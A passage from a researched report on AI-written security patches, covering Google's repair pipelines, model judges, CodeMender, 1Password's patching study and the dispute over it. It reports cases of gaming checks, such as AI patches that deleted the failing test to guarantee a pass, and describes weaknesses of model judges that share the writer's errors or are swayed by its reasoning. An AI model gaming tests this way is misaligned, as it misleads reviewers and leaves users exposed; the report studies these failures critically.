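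2. A small machine-learning model, trained on thousands of past bugs, chose the file most likely to need a change.
3. A language model received that file and the error, and wrote a patch.
4. The pipeline built the patched code and ran the tests and sanitizers on it. If one model failed after a few attempts, the pipeline tried another.
5. The team read the patches that passed and sent the ones they approved to the *code owners*, the engineers responsible for that part of Google's code.

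Google's best model, trained on several thousand earlier sanitizer fixes, repaired 15% of the bugs, compared with about 5% for the first models the team tried. Keller told Dark Reading, a security news site, that the automated build and tests removed a "large portion" of the invalid patches.

The team then rejected another 10–20% of the patches by reading them. Some did not fix the bug, and others made the code worse. Nowakowski and Keller mention suggestions that deleted the failing test, which guarantees a pass. Another suggestion made parallel code run sequentially to avoid a data race, in which two threads use the same memory without coordinating. It added a comment that the code "cannot run in parallel because it causes a data race". This ends the race but gives up any speed the parallel code provided.

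Code owners accepted about 95% of the remaining patches without discussion. So of every 100 patches that had passed the automated checks, 80 to 90 reached an owner, and roughly 76 to 86 were accepted without discussion. Google's engineers have a harder time getting their own changes accepted. Nowakowski and Keller suggest that the first round of review had already removed most of the bad patches, but also that owners may have trusted the patches more because a machine wrote them. The acceptance rate can't show which explanation is right, because approving a bad patch raises it as much as approving a good one. Nowakowski and Keller conclude that people must still review a patch that passes every test.

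### Plausible patches and equivalent ones

In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how many plausible patches were correct. They had an agent called Passerine, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, make 20 separate attempts at each of 178 bugs that Google's developers had already fixed. They then read the plausible patches to find those that had the same effect as the developers' fixes.

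| Who or what reported the bug | Bugs | With a plausible patch | With an equivalent patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| A tool that finds tests whose result depends on the order they run in | 50 | 68% | 24% |
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The gap is widest for the order-dependent tests because the check re-ran them only in the one order that had failed, so a patch could pass without removing the dependence. For bugs that people had reported, the check was the developer's test, which Passerine did not have access to. Few patches passed it, but most of the bugs with a plausible patch also had one equivalent to the developer's fix.

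These figures count a bug as solved if any of the 20 attempts produced an equivalent patch. A pipeline that merges patches without human review has to select one of those attempts, and it could select an incorrect one.

### Declining a bug before trying to fix it

Rondon and colleagues had begun to explore *abstention*, which means not attempting bugs that the agent is unlikely to fix. *Abstain and Validate* tests this idea on 174 bugs reported by people. A small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first receives the bug's title and description and a list of the agent's tools. It must answer with a single word, "success" or "failure", and the agent attempts the bug only if the model assigns "success" a probability of at least 0.5.

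The prompt works better with five guidelines that the researchers wrote after reading 50 other bug reports. For example, a bug is more promising if its report points to the exact file or function and the fix is likely to be small.

Without abstention, a single attempt succeeded about 11% of the time. Abstention cut the list to 39 bugs and raised the success rate to 21%. But the agent fixed 47 of the original 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, and the published rates imply that abstention discarded about 30 of those.

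Google did not use abstention on bugs reported by sanitizers, because those reports already include a way to reproduce the failure. Its results therefore provide little evidence about how well abstention works on the memory flaws that most security patching systems deal with.

### What a model judge sees

*Abstain and Validate* also describes a model judge for finished patches. It works in four steps:

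1. The system builds the patched code and runs the tests that depend directly on the changed files. If the bug came with a test that reproduces it, the system replays that test instead.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the bug report and the original contents of the files that the patch changes. It writes a *fix specification*, a list of what a correct fix must do, without seeing the patch.
3. In a separate call, the model receives the bug report, the patch, the agent's test results and the specification. The prompt tells it to act as a software engineer reviewing the attempt, and to answer whether the bug is fixed and why.
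4. The system turns the answer into a score. A "no" scores zero. A "yes" scores

exp((ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₘ) / *m*),

where *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *m* tokens (pieces of words) in its answer. A high score means that the model found its own wording predictable, which is some way from knowing that the patch is correct. In the paper's examples, two wrong patches scored 0.63 and 0.60, and a correct one scored 0.65.

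The score is still useful for sorting a large batch. On the bugs reported by people, the researchers compared accepting every "yes" with accepting only the highest scores:

| Patches accepted | Share of wrong patches accepted | Chance of accepting a correct patch, averaged over bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Every "yes" | 28% | 54% |
| Top quarter by score | 13% | 36% |
| Top tenth by score | 4% | 16% |

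The false acceptance rates in the table make the judge look more accurate than it is, because they seem to include wrong patches that the builds and tests had already removed. The paper's appendix implies that the judge accepted 42% of the wrong patches that reached it.

Combining abstention with the top-tenth rule raised the success rate from 11% to 53%. That would save a reviewer a lot of wasted reading, but nearly half of the surviving patches were still wrong, and only 12 of the 174 bugs had any patch left. Such a cut-off also ranks patches against each other, so the top tenth of a batch could go through even if every patch in it were wrong.

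#### Patches that already stop the crash

The judge helped less with sanitizer bugs, which are closest to the flaws in this field's security benchmarks. The researchers first discarded every patch that failed the reproduction test. Half of the remaining patches were correct, compared with 62% of the tenth that the judge rated highest. The judge did not meaningfully improve results for data races and uninitialised values, the two most common types.

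The researchers suspect that a patch that passes a real reproduction test is harder to judge, because the test has already removed the obvious failures. In their example, a lock stops a data race but makes other threads wait too long. A model may see that the race is gone and approve the patch, while a Google developer would reject it.

Sampling more patches per bug worked better than judging them. When the researchers drew four patches per bug from those that passed the reproduction test, at least one was correct 74% of the time, though someone still has to identify the correct one.

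### Errors that the writer and the judge share

A judge is most useful when its mistakes differ from the patch writer's. Suppose two judges each accept 30% of wrong patches. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of wrong patches get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If they accept the same wrong patches, 30% still get past both.

*Abstain and Validate* describes a case where the repair agent's patch and the specification used to judge it contained the same mistake. A web tool displayed test results, and results from one module needed to link to a different page. The bug report did not explain how to recognise those results. The repair agent looked through existing test files and guessed that the `archive_file` field marked them, but the correct field was `ts_version`. The specification was written without sight of the patch, but it also named `archive_file`. The judge approved the patch because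 it "perfectly matches the fix specification".

Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the patch and judged it, so a different model might have caught the mistake. But the report lacked the necessary fact, and another model could have made the same guess from the same files. The researchers think a small piece of human feedback would probably have been enough. The case shows that the writer and the judge can share an error, but the researchers don't measure how often this happens.

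The judge can also repeat the agent's assumption about where the bug is, because the specification draws on the files the agent chose to edit. In the mruby case, the mistake was in the compiler, but the agent added a guard in the virtual machine. A judge set up this way would receive the virtual machine's code and might never receive the faulty line in the compiler.

A judge may approve more wrong patches if it reads the repair agent's reasoning. The researchers tested a judge that had no specification and read the full log of the repair attempt, including that reasoning. On bugs reported by people, it approved about 93% of the wrong patches that had passed the builds and tests, compared with 42% for the judge with a specification. The judges differed in both the specification and the log, so the log may not be the cause. But the researchers suspect that a model is easier to persuade once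 it has seen a patch, which would explain why abstention catches some cases that the judge misses.

### What a judge can do that a test cannot

The best argument for model judges is that they can consider what a program is for. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) give an example from Google's code in which a program read a field before its value was set. A patch that sets the field to any value stops the sanitizer from reporting an error. But only one value meant "unset", and any other could have made the program behave as if someone had made a choice. A test catches that mistake only if its author thought to check the value, whereas a model judge can compare the patch with a written requirement.

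Likewise, a model that reviews the photo-site patch that rejects every caption can detect that the patch disables captioning, even if no test uploads a caption.

For each bug, Shi and colleagues wrote such requirements into a *rubric* that gives the root cause, what a valid fix must do, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. A model drafted the rubric from the bug report and the official fix, and developers edited the draft. The judge, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, then received the bug report, the patch and the rubric, and returned its reasoning, a verdict of "valid" or "invalid", and a short justification.

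The researchers tested the judge on 115 patches for 48 sanitizer bugs. All the patches passed the test that had exposed the bug. Three people labelled each patch using the rubric and discussed any disagreement, and they ended with 44 valid patches and 71 invalid ones. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that the paper reports:

| What the judge received besides the bug report and patch | Valid patches rejected | Invalid patches accepted |
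|---|---|---|
| Rubric edited by developers | 3 of 44 (7%) | 22 of 71 (31%) |
| Rubric as the model drafted it | About 15 of 44 (34%) | About 19 of 71 (27%) |
| Official fix, with no rubric | About 7 of 44 (16%) | About 29 of 71 (41%) |

Developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. Many had required things that a correct fix didn't need, or had allowed only the official way of making the repair. The edits led the judge to accept many more valid patches, which is the only reason its precision rose. They didn't reduce false acceptance, so the counts don't support Shi and colleagues' claim that the edits corrected errors that had caused the judge to accept invalid patches.

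With the edited rubrics, the judge's rejections were reliable, since 49 of the 52 patches it rejected were invalid. Its acceptances were much less reliable, since 22 of the 63 patches it accepted were also invalid. The judge therefore works well as a filter, but a system that merged every patch it accepted would merge many invalid ones.

#### Patches that people found hard

The three human raters had initially disagreed on 14 of the 22 invalid patches that the judge accepted. Of the 81 patches on which the raters agreed from the start, 46 were invalid, and the judge accepted 8 of those (17%). Of the disputed patches, 25 were invalid, and the judge accepted 14 (56%).

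Part of the problem is that people judge whether a patch is "valid" by different standards unless they agree on written criteria. In an earlier trial, three of the researchers wrote their own rubrics and labelled 52 patches. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three new raters who shared a set of agreed rubrics reached 0.66. Some of the judge's "errors" are therefore disagreements about the standard, such as whether a patch may contain unnecessary changes.

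The study's rejection rate calls for the same caution. The judge rejected 219 (43.5%) of the 504 patches that passed the reproduction test. About 61% of those rejections were for breaking a specific requirement in the rubric, such as one on coding style or memory management. The judge rejected the other 86 patches, 17% of the 504, for missing the root cause, leaving the repair incomplete or introducing a new problem. It was sometimes wrong, citing compilation errors in five patches that had compiled and passed.

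A rubric also needs an official fix to draw on and developers to edit it. The effort is worthwhile when researchers want to score hundreds of patches for the same bugs. A new flaw has no official fix yet, and editing a rubric could take as long as reading the patch.

### CodeMender and its 72 fixes

CodeMender, the agent that added the bounds annotations to libwebp, has tools for static analysis, fuzzing, differential testing, solvers and dynamic analysis, which examines a program while it runs. Popa and Flynn describe a case in which the crash report showed a buffer overflow, but CodeMender used a debugger and code search to trace the crash to a mistake in how the program kept track of nested elements while reading an XML file.

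A model judge then compares the original and modified code for changes in what the program does. If it finds one, the agent revises the patch and tries again. This feedback helps the agent repair the patch, but it means the judge's final approval is not a held-out check.

When Google announced CodeMender in October 2025, open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes over six months. Some of these projects were as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

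The 72 fixes passed the automated checks and at least one human review. They are good evidence that CodeMender can write useful patches, but an error rate can't be calculated from them because Google has not published how many patches passed CodeMender's checks, how many of those its researchers rejected, or how many maintainers turned down. Google also has not published a false acceptance rate for CodeMender's judge. The rates above are for other Google systems, which ran on a model from 2025.

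Later documentation doesn't give an error rate either. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, which lists the Gemini 4 models, states that CodeMender "doesn't publish formal per-language evaluations". Customers can choose between several models, so even a published error rate might not apply to all of them.

### Who approves a patch in 2026

Google released a preview of CodeMender to its cloud customers in July 2026. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) states that developers manually review and approve its patches before any code enters the repository, the project's official store of code. The agent now also builds a PoV for each suspected flaw and runs it in a customer-managed sandbox (an isolated environment) to confirm that the flaw is real before fixing it.

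Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs* sets out what happens when a customer asks for a fix:

1. CodeMender writes a candidate patch.
2. It applies the patch to a copy of the code in the sandbox.
3. It runs the customer's own build command, to check that the program compiles and its tests pass.
4. It replays the PoV to check that the attack no longer works.

The third step depends on the customer's tests, and a build command that runs none would check only that the program compiles. The product also uses a model judge to look for lost or altered features. Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, writes that the judge is there "to guarantee" that a patch follows the organisation's rules and does not break its business logic. None of the judges for which Google has published figures is reliable enough to come close to guaranteeing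 this.

By default, CodeMender asks the user to confirm each change before writing it to a file. A setting turns off these confirmations, letting the agent change files in the user's working copy without approval. Committing those changes to the repository is a separate step. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* describes a "strict human-in-the-loop governance model" in which CodeMender never pushes code to production repositories and a developer must review every patch before committing it.

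CodeMender can also run unattended in a customer's automated pipeline, so a customer could presumably write a script that commits every patch without review. That would break the rule on Google's product page, but the customer would be the one deciding to do it, and Google has published no error rate to inform that decision.

Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has also attached CodeMender's patches to the reports it sends open-source projects about memory flaws in C and C++ programs. According to Kilian and Ingram's *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), the system first checks that a patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's functional tests. Google's engineers then review each patch, but only "as a temporary measure during this beta phase". The system sends no patches to projects that forbid AI-written code.

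When that phase ends, Google would remove a round of human review, though maintainers will still decide what to merge. In the 2024 pipeline, that review caught mistakes in 10–20% of the patches that had passed every automated check. CodeMender is a much stronger system and may leave far fewer mistakes to catch, but any that remain would go straight to maintainers. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers already have more AI-written submissions than they can handle.

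## What human review catches, misses and costs

Google keeps a person at the end of its pipeline because its automated checks let wrong patches through, but human reviewers let them through too. To replace reviewers, automated checks would only need to make fewer or less harmful mistakes than reviewers do. Knowing how many mistakes reviewers make would help with that comparison, but few people have measured this.

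### Defects in human-written fixes

*SoK*, the 2025 survey of repair research, cites an estimate that 12% of security patches are defective. The estimate comes from a study of 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects, all published by the end of 2016. The researchers looked for vulnerabilities with more than one patch, excluded those whose patches all arrived within a day, and had 440 left (14.2%). They read a random 50 of these and found that the first patch was incomplete in 26 cases and introduced an error in 17. Applying those shares to all 440 suggests that about 7% of the 3,094 vulnerabilities had an incomplete first patch and about 5% had one that introduced a new error.

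Four of the 50 had both problems, so adding the two figures counts some vulnerabilities twice. The share with at least one defect is closer to 11% (78% of 14.2%, because 39 of the 50 had a defect). That figure is a minimum, because the search could find a follow-up patch only if the public record or the patch's description linked it to the vulnerability. The search would also miss any defect that nobody had noticed.

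Fixes for ordinary bugs seem to go wrong at least as often. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) estimated that roughly 15% to 25% of fixes in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system were incorrect.

Estimates of how many security patches are incomplete vary with how hard researchers look. Qi and colleagues got 2.6% by counting catalogued follow-ups, the search through change histories gave 7%, and Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote new attacks that got past 40 of 101 official fixes. The samples differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect this pattern if most incomplete fixes go unnoticed.

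Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, examined 26 defective security fixes in the Linux kernel. They found these by searching public records for words such as "incomplete", so the collection can't give an error rate, but it does show how experienced developers go wrong:

- *They treated the symptom.* The fix for CVE-2017-5986 removed an assertion, and the kernel could then release the same memory twice.
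- *They missed similar code.* One fix corrected several file systems but left out tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. The omission later received its own CVE number.
- *They made a slip in the repair.* One patch cleared the same padding field twice and never cleared the one beside it, which went on leaking data. The correction came 1,564 days later.

AI systems make the first two mistakes as well. The kernel patches were mostly small, averaging about 33 added lines, and the kernel has a stricter process for security fixes than for other changes. Most of the follow-ups still took 50 to 200 days.

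Attackers use these gaps. Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, tracked 24 attacks in 2020 that exploited flaws before a fix existed. According to CyberScoop, the team's Maddie Stone said better investigation and patching might have prevented a quarter of them. In some cases the attackers had changed only a line or two of an old attack.

### How often reviewers catch a wrong patch

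The 12% figure covers patches that projects had merged, so it isn't the reviewers' error rate. It also depends on how good the patch writers were, and some projects may not have had a reviewer.

Suppose that 12% of a project's merged patches are wrong, and that its reviewers never reject a correct one. Reviewers who differ greatly in how well they spot wrong patches could produce that result. The last column shows what would happen if they were just as good at spotting those from an AI system that got half of its patches wrong.

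| Wrong patches per 100 that people submit | Share of wrong patches that reviewers stop | Wrong share of merged patches if half of submissions are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23% | 44% |
| 30 | 68% | 24% |
| 50 | 86% | 12% |

A project with good human contributors could therefore have weak reviewers and not find out until the contributors changed.

An experiment could measure how well reviewers catch wrong security patches by giving them a mix of correct and wrong ones, with no official fix to consult and only their usual review time. Very few such experiments seem to exist. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people labelled patches for research, often with the official fix in front of them. Even then, they often disagreed, for instance about which patches fixed only a symptom of the vulnerability.

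Human reviewers in Google's 2024 pipeline rejected 10–20% of the patches that had passed every automated check, which is the most direct evidence that reading patches is useful. Nobody has published how many wrong patches those reviewers missed.

Researchers still treat human judgement as the standard. *SoK* found that 56 of the 79 repair papers it surveyed used manual checks, alone or with other methods. Reviewers' mistakes can therefore distort the error rates reported for automated checks.

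### What a reviewer knows

Reviewers may know what the program is supposed to do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with *logic bugs*, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work, such as a photo site's rule that strangers must not see private photos. A maintainer who knows the rule can reject a patch that breaks it.

Models can have some of this knowledge too. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. But a model has to infer the rule from the code, the documentation or its general knowledge, while a maintainer may have been present when the project decided on it.

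Reviewers may also know which inputs to trust. The AI-written Wireshark patch got this wrong by treating a packet's claimed length as if it had been verified. Claimed and verified lengths are both ordinary numbers in the code, and a test exposes the mistake only if its author thought of a packet whose claimed length is false.

People have the weakest advantage in their knowledge of related code. A maintainer might remember that album titles use the same copying code as captions, but the kernel developers who fixed several file systems forgot tmpfs. Liu and colleagues built a tool that turns a known fix into a pattern and looks for similar code that lacks the fix. They applied it to 1,615 kernel vulnerabilities and found two incomplete fixes that nobody had reported.

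### 1Password's test on six complex flaws

In August 2026, 1Password, which makes a password manager, published the first study from its new security lab, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. In it, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with ChatGPT 5.5, on six vulnerabilities. One was "Copy Fail", a Linux flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The others were in Chrome, the Exim mail server, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI.

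The researchers chose flaws that became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. They also required each official fix to involve several files, functions or paths through the code. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team wanted flaws serious enough that defenders would want a fix quickly and might turn to a language model.

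Each agent worked in three modes: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, and free exploration. Each flaw had nine prompts, some of which included wrong information about the cause or the repair. Each agent made 20 attempts at each combination of mode and prompt, for 540 patches per agent and flaw (3 × 9 × 20), or 6,480 in all. The researchers removed 400 attempts in which the agent appeared to have looked up the official patch. Both models then graded every remaining patch, and the researchers averaged the grades.

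1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most patches in the last group added no new flaw but left a way to attack the program. These patches made up 49.3% of the total, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror*.

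More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI features to Java programs, passed users' text to an evaluator that could run code hidden in it. Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the text before it reached the evaluator. 1Password's preferred repair replaces the evaluator with a restricted one, so it no longer matters if the filter misses a character. A reviewer who knows the text comes from strangers has good reason to insist on that repair, even if the filter stops every attack tried so far.

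### Why 26% and 86% can both be right

Trail of Bits published a rebuttal, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, on 15 September 2026. Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and the agents used only default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the PoV supplied with the task, excluding cases where the agent seemed to have used the official fix.

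The 86% is a replay score, and the 26% is an estimate of the share of patches that were correct. A patch that blocks the supplied attack but misses another route to the flaw counts as a success in the first figure and a failure in the second. PatchBench found a similarly large gap between the two kinds of score, and Trail of Bits itself called 86% an upper bound. The two figures cover different sets of patches, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give the share of PoV-blocking patches that were correct.

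The objection to the prompts is fair if the 26% is meant to measure what the agents can do, but it matters less if the aim is to test what happens when developers give an agent bad information, as they sometimes will. 1Password reports a success rate of 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance, so removing the misleading prompts would raise the average by only about five points. However, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a fierce attack by the blogger Davi Ottenheimer, quotes the original paper as giving 65.0% for correct guidance. The two figures may count different things, but neither source explains the difference. If 65.0% is the better measure, the misleading prompts lowered the average a great deal.

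The study also doesn't show what the agents could have done with more reasoning. Codex ran at its default reasoning setting, medium, and Claude Code at its default, high. 1Password now accepts that its constraints may have limited the agents.

Both companies had an interest in the outcome. 1Password sells security products and was launching a lab. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a programme to fix open-source software with AI, and 1Password's paper uses two patches from that programme to illustrate the limits of AI patching. Trail of Bits was also the most recent former employer of all the paper's authors, according to *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* by Hussain (2026), who used to work there herself. She has her own complaints about the paper, including arithmetic errors and its claim that there was very little earlier work, which it makes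 without citing Meta's AutoPatchBench.

### Mistakes in the grading

The figures Ottenheimer takes from the paper's later pages deserve attention, although his tone is hostile and he accuses 1Password of deliberate deception. When the researchers checked a sample of the models' grades by hand, they agreed with only 65.9% of them.

The graders used an incomplete answer key for the Copy Fail patches. It included the kernel maintainers' first fix, which contained an *off-by-one error* (a mistake of one in a count or position), but not their correction in the next change. Of 783 AI patches for this flaw, 248 had the same error, and the graders caught it in 24. For the Chrome flaw, about 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the problem to another function instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of those too.

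These mistakes made the AI patches look better than they were, but the misleading prompts and low reasoning settings made them look worse. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger, so the 26% could be too high or too low.

The study also has no human baseline for how often skilled developers would fix these six flaws correctly at the first attempt, given the same information and a similar time limit. The kernel's maintainers did not fix Copy Fail correctly at their first attempt.

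### Reviewer time

Writing a patch is now cheap. In 1Password's study, each patch attempt, including automated validation, cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. Neither figure includes the cost of confirming that the flaw is gone and the program still behaves as it should.

Reviewing AI-written patches can easily cost more than generating them. If 26% of patches are correct, a reviewer has to read about four to find a correct one. Experts in the AI Cyber Challenge study spent roughly 45 minutes on each contest patch. At that rate, finding a correct one would take nearly three hours of an expert's time, while generating the four patches costs about $10.

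Mierczuk and colleagues, quoted by Wheeler, go further and argue that judging whether a patch is fully correct often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. If so, reviewing several bad AI patches takes longer than fixing the flaw by hand.

The argument is strongest for accepting a patch. Rejecting one can take much less understanding, because a single input that still triggers the flaw is enough, and a machine can often find one. If automated checks had removed every patch in 1Password's study that left a flaw or added one, the reviewer would have read only 46 of every 100 patches, and the review time per good patch would have fallen from 2.9 hours to 1.3.

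A more ambitious reply is to have people review only the patches that automated checks can't settle. 1Password deliberately chose complex flaws, and Wheeler points out that many others can be fixed by changing one line or a few neighbouring ones, which AI does especially well. In the study behind the 12% figure, the median security patch changed seven lines, and 70% of patches changed only one file. But a patch's size is a poor guide to whether it needs review. Most of Liu and colleagues' defective kernel patches were small, and a fix that refuses a long caption also differs by only a line or two from one that shortens it.

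### Backlogs and delay

Maintainers had more to review in 2026 because AI systems had become good at finding flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in its first week the programme found hundreds of bugs and produced 64 pull requests (proposed changes) and 51 bug reports across 19 projects. The company describes maintainers as already stretched, and they must also separate real flaws from convincing false alarms.

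Anthropic runs a similar effort, Project Glasswing, and said in May that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than find them. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the project's findings had been patched. He also complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to understand why, so review may be only part of the explanation.

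Attackers can exploit a flaw while its fix waits. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces a timeline for a serious flaw in PHP, which the security company Wiz discovered with the help of AI models on 19 August 2026. Within two days, Wiz had confirmed that attackers could use it to run code on sites built with Drupal and WordPress. Wiz reported the flaw to PHP's security team on 24 August and, according to the timeline, PHP acknowledged the report four weeks later, on 21 September. After a leaked video showed the attack working, other people developed their own versions, which were circulating more widely by 21 October.

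Reviewing a fix in public can reveal the flaw to attackers. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) describes automated tools that watch public code repositories, and AI agents that can work out an attack from a general description. The reader also cites a figure of minus seven days, from the annual M-Trends report, for the average time to exploit a flaw. A negative figure would normally mean that attacks begin before the patch is out. This evidence is second-hand, but if it is right, even a short delay in releasing a patch matters.

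Merging a bad patch quickly also leaves users exposed, often for longer. In the study behind the 12% figure, an incomplete fix typically stayed incomplete for about 180 days. Suppose review delays every patch by a week, and each incomplete patch it stops would otherwise have left the flaw open for 180 days. Review then reduces total exposure if it stops at least 4% of patches (7/180). If the delay is four weeks, it has to stop about 16%.

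This calculation assumes that a day with an incomplete patch is as dangerous as a day with no patch, although the incomplete patch at least blocks the published attack. It also assumes that a good replacement for a rejected patch is ready immediately. Still, it suggests that the length of the review queue matters as much as the reviewers' skill. If the patches in Google's 2024 pipeline were typical security fixes, a week's delay would easily be worthwhile at that pipeline's rejection rate, but a month's delay might not be.

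### Who signs off

OpenSSF's guide tells developers not to presume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. It compares AI systems to junior developers, who can write a lot of straightforward code but are weaker on problems that are complex or depend on local knowledge. The guide includes advice on verifying fixes but does not claim that this advice is sufficient, and its assessment covers only the models of 2026.

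Anthropic gave 1Password more specific advice, which was to verify patches by running the program rather than inspecting the code, and to keep experts in the relevant field as the final reviewers "at current model capabilities". Mierczuk and colleagues likewise want oversight from engineers who know the codebase. They disagree with the AI companies mainly about how often the patches are good, not about who should approve them.

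Patch the Planet pairs Trail of Bits' engineers with each project's maintainers. It submits fixes as pull requests, so a maintainer must merge them before they enter the official code. CodeMender's patches also need a developer's approval.

Maintainers who make the final decision can choose badly. The maintainers of freenginx, a web server, rejected a patch from Trail of Bits and wrote their own. According to Ottenheimer, the maintainers' patch let any client crash the server.
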